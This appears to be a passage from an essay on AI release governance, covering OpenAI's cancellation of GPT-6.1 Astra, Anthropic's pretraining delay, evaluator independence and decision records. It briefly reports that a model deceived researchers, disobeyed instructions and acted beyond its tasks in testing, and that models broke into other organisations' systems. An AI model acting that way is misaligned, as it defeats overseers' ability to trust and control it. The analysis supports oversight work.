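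Developers also have to keep reviewing the release decision after launch. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to its system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra (OpenAI, 2026, change log). Under the framework, significant new features can make an earlier Capabilities or Safeguards Report inapplicable. An always-on agent has more opportunities to exceed its instructions than one that answers a question and waits. A reviewer should ask whether the Safety Advisory Group considered these agents separately or relied on the reports from early September.

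### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI cancelled the release rather than delaying it. It had planned to launch the model in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks.

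This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's process can reject a model. The company had already paid to train it, and expected it to be much better at working without human help. The case also shows why a new version needs its own release decision. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, so a reviewer might have assumed that its direct successor would behave at least as well.

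But the public still doesn't know where "the bar" was. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the company's standard for safeguards as too vague, and the cancellation did not clarify it. If OpenAI published GPT-6.1's failing results beside the passing results of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, readers could work out roughly what standard it applies, and the numbers would not help an attacker.

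### What Anthropic delayed

News reports disagreed about what Anthropic announced on 30 November. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) described a delay in training. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in releases. CyberScoop reported that the six weeks applied to the release and that Anthropic was also limiting employees' use of the model.

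The source for all of them was *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive that describes three separate steps. The six weeks apply only to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January".

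| What Anthropic held back | Reason Amodei gave | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining of its next model** | To improve alignment and the security of the weights | Enough progress by January, or the delay may grow |
| **General release of new frontier models** | Misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models | Better classifiers |
| **Full internal deployment of one frontier model** | To continue testing | Stronger monitoring and controls |

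Of the three, the pretraining delay prevents theft most effectively, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet, but it is also the hardest to verify. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the next stage of their development, in which case the pause would hardly set it back. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the company's training schedule.

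Other changes make it less likely that the delay is a token gesture. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from improving model capabilities to projects including alignment. Amodei also wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, the delay differs from the earlier training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI, which came after both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing.

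Some critics think the delay is much too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. That argument is mainly about superintelligent AI. For cyber risk alone, six weeks could be enough to fix known security weaknesses, but it is far too little time to reach the protection against states that the SL5 standard aims for.

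### Commercial pressure

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead. An executive deciding whether to run one more round of tests knows this and that competitors may not wait.

The stock market has added another pressure. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in August when OpenAI paused some of its work. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to continue, but by early September it had announced a training pause too. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry attributed this to a public letter, signed by leaders of both companies, that asked for a way to slow frontier development if necessary.

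Investors do not always react badly to caution. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, and Nolan reported that they rose 11 days later on news of the training delay. One day's price is weak evidence, and investors may expect a delay in training to have no effect on sales for months. They could react very differently to a company that has to withdraw a popular product.

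Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, those companies become more interested in adopting it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this can happen but thinks Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate. He adds that a company racing to stay ahead also encourages everyone else to race. Both effects are plausible, but knowing about them doesn't help an executive decide what to do about a model that is ready to sell but has a weak safeguard.

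### When a competitor releases first

OpenAI's framework includes a clause for the case in which another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
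- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

There is a sensible reason for such a clause, because strict refusals do little to slow criminals who can download an equally capable model.

The third condition is weak because it sets a relative standard. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of harmful cyber requests and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. OpenAI could drop to 65% and still be more protective. If every developer had the same clause, the least careful one would in effect set the minimum for all of them. The first condition is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the overall risk has risen, and each company's contribution may look small on its own.

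Competitors' behaviour can also influence a decision when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has to announce a formal reduction in the safeguards it requires, but it could apply the existing standard more leniently without announcing it. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the group would have recommended the same release if no competitor had a similar model. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its 1 September post on Astra.

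Anthropic has moved away from binding itself. After the February rewrite, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Futurism). In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. The pretraining delay shows that it sometimes uses that freedom, but it could also choose not to pause without breaking a promise. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in early 2025 that its adoption of its framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

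### Criticism from staff

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

OpenAI's reply has some support, since the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before. But Robinson's criticism deserves weight because outsiders learn about OpenAI's models largely from the reports that Robinson's team wrote. Someone in that job can see which findings arrived too late to change a launch and which warnings colleagues weakened in editing. Robinson's complaint about culture is too general to establish that either happened, but it is a reason for the board to interview the report writers without their managers present.

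Such interviews have become more important since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 9 October, because staff who fear for their jobs may not raise an objection unless asked.

### How independent outside reviewers are

An outside reviewer can correct for some of these pressures, but only if the developer cannot control the result. Under OpenAI's framework, outside testing depends heavily on the company's choices. OpenAI works with independent evaluators if it thinks a release warrants doing so and if suitable testing is available, and its Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to get outside opinions. Anthropic at least requires its Trust to approve the reviewers of the company's Risk Reports.

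Payment is the most obvious source of influence. A testing company that earns much of its income from one developer has reason to avoid a finding that would end the relationship. METR has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still depends on them for access. The Illinois audit law will forbid payment that depends on the audit's result, but the developer will still choose its auditor.

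Evaluators' access can matter even more than money. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had committed to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with "employee-like access", and had begun working with them. CyberScoop identifies METR, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as embedded evaluators. Accenture has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, so it is a poor choice to judge whether a profitable launch should wait, though it may be well qualified to check whether staff follow procedures.

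"Employee-like access" needs a definition because employees' access varies widely. Anthropic, for example, promises to share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, but not with all of them. An evaluator with an ordinary engineer's access might never see the most important passages. For a cyber review, the evaluator should be able to read the full reports, query versions of the model with reduced safeguards, inspect monitoring records and interview staff privately, but does not need a copy of the weights.

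Embedded evaluators also have more time. A tester who receives a finished model three days before a deadline can look for serious faults but can hardly examine how the company trained it. An embedded evaluator can follow the model from its first checkpoints and check claims about events that leave no public trace, such as whether a pretraining run started six weeks late. But evaluators who work beside the staff for months may begin to share their assumptions. Rotating them every year or so would help.

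An evaluator's review benefits people outside the developer only if the evaluator is free to publish it. METR's October report on OpenAI's monitoring showed that a reviewer could publish unwelcome findings, but it described the system as it had been in July. Findings published that late could not affect a launch in September. Before a release, the evaluator should be free to publish a short conclusion on whether its access was adequate and whether the evidence supports the decision. The technical details can follow once they are safe to share.

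All of these arrangements are voluntary, and a developer could end them when they become inconvenient. According to Ortutay, Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, along with testing by government agencies or by organisations those agencies license. That would be a considerable improvement, especially if the government rather than the developer assigned the evaluators.

### What a decision record should contain

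A decision record is a dated document, signed before launch, so that others can later see what the company knew and why it released the model. OpenAI promises to document the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. The table lists what a fuller record could include, with examples for an imaginary model.

| Part | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
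| **Evidence** | Every test and its result, the version tested, and what nobody tested | The model completed 7 of 10 attacks on a hardened network. No test had active defenders. |
| **Threshold** | The finding, and how the reviewers interpreted any vague words | "Many" meant five products. The model defeated three, but testers stopped early, so the company treats the threshold as crossed. |
| **Dissent** | Each objection in the objector's own words, with the reply | Two of nine advisers wanted four more weeks of jailbreak testing. The chief executive allowed two. |
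| **Residual risk** | What could still go wrong, how likely it is, and who accepted it | Testers needed about 300 hours to find a universal jailbreak. The chief executive accepts that a well-funded group could find another. |
| **Conditions** | Limits on users, features and time | Only vetted users may develop exploits. Any always-on agent needs a new decision. |
| **Withdrawal triggers** | Events that require action, the deadline, and who can act | If a universal jailbreak remains unfixed after 48 hours, the safety officer on duty restricts the model. |

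Dissent is what companies are most likely to leave out of the record of a release decision. If the advisers report only their final recommendation, a five-to-four split can look like agreement. The record should include minority views, even if the public version omits names, and show whether the chief executive followed the advisers' recommendation. The board should see the full version before launch.

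A developer should state the residual risk specifically enough that the estimate could turn out to be wrong. An example is "We expect fewer than five confirmed cases of serious misuse in the first 90 days." If there are 20 cases, the company has to explain what it misjudged. "Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk" is too vague to test this way, because it is consistent with almost any later event.

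Withdrawal triggers, like thresholds, are useful because people choose them more honestly before they know what they will have to give up to follow them. OpenAI's framework requires the company to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, but sets no deadline and does not require the company to restrict the model in the meantime. A written trigger would make restriction the default while staff investigate.

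The response can depend on how serious the problem is. A jailbreak that affects only exploit development might justify suspending that ability for everyone except vetted users, while a model that attacks systems on its own might have to go offline completely. The officer on duty needs the authority to do either without the chief executive's approval, and staff should rehearse both before launch. They should also arrange a substitute for customers, such as hospitals, that use the model to defend their networks. Otherwise, the harm to those customers will become a reason to keep the model running.
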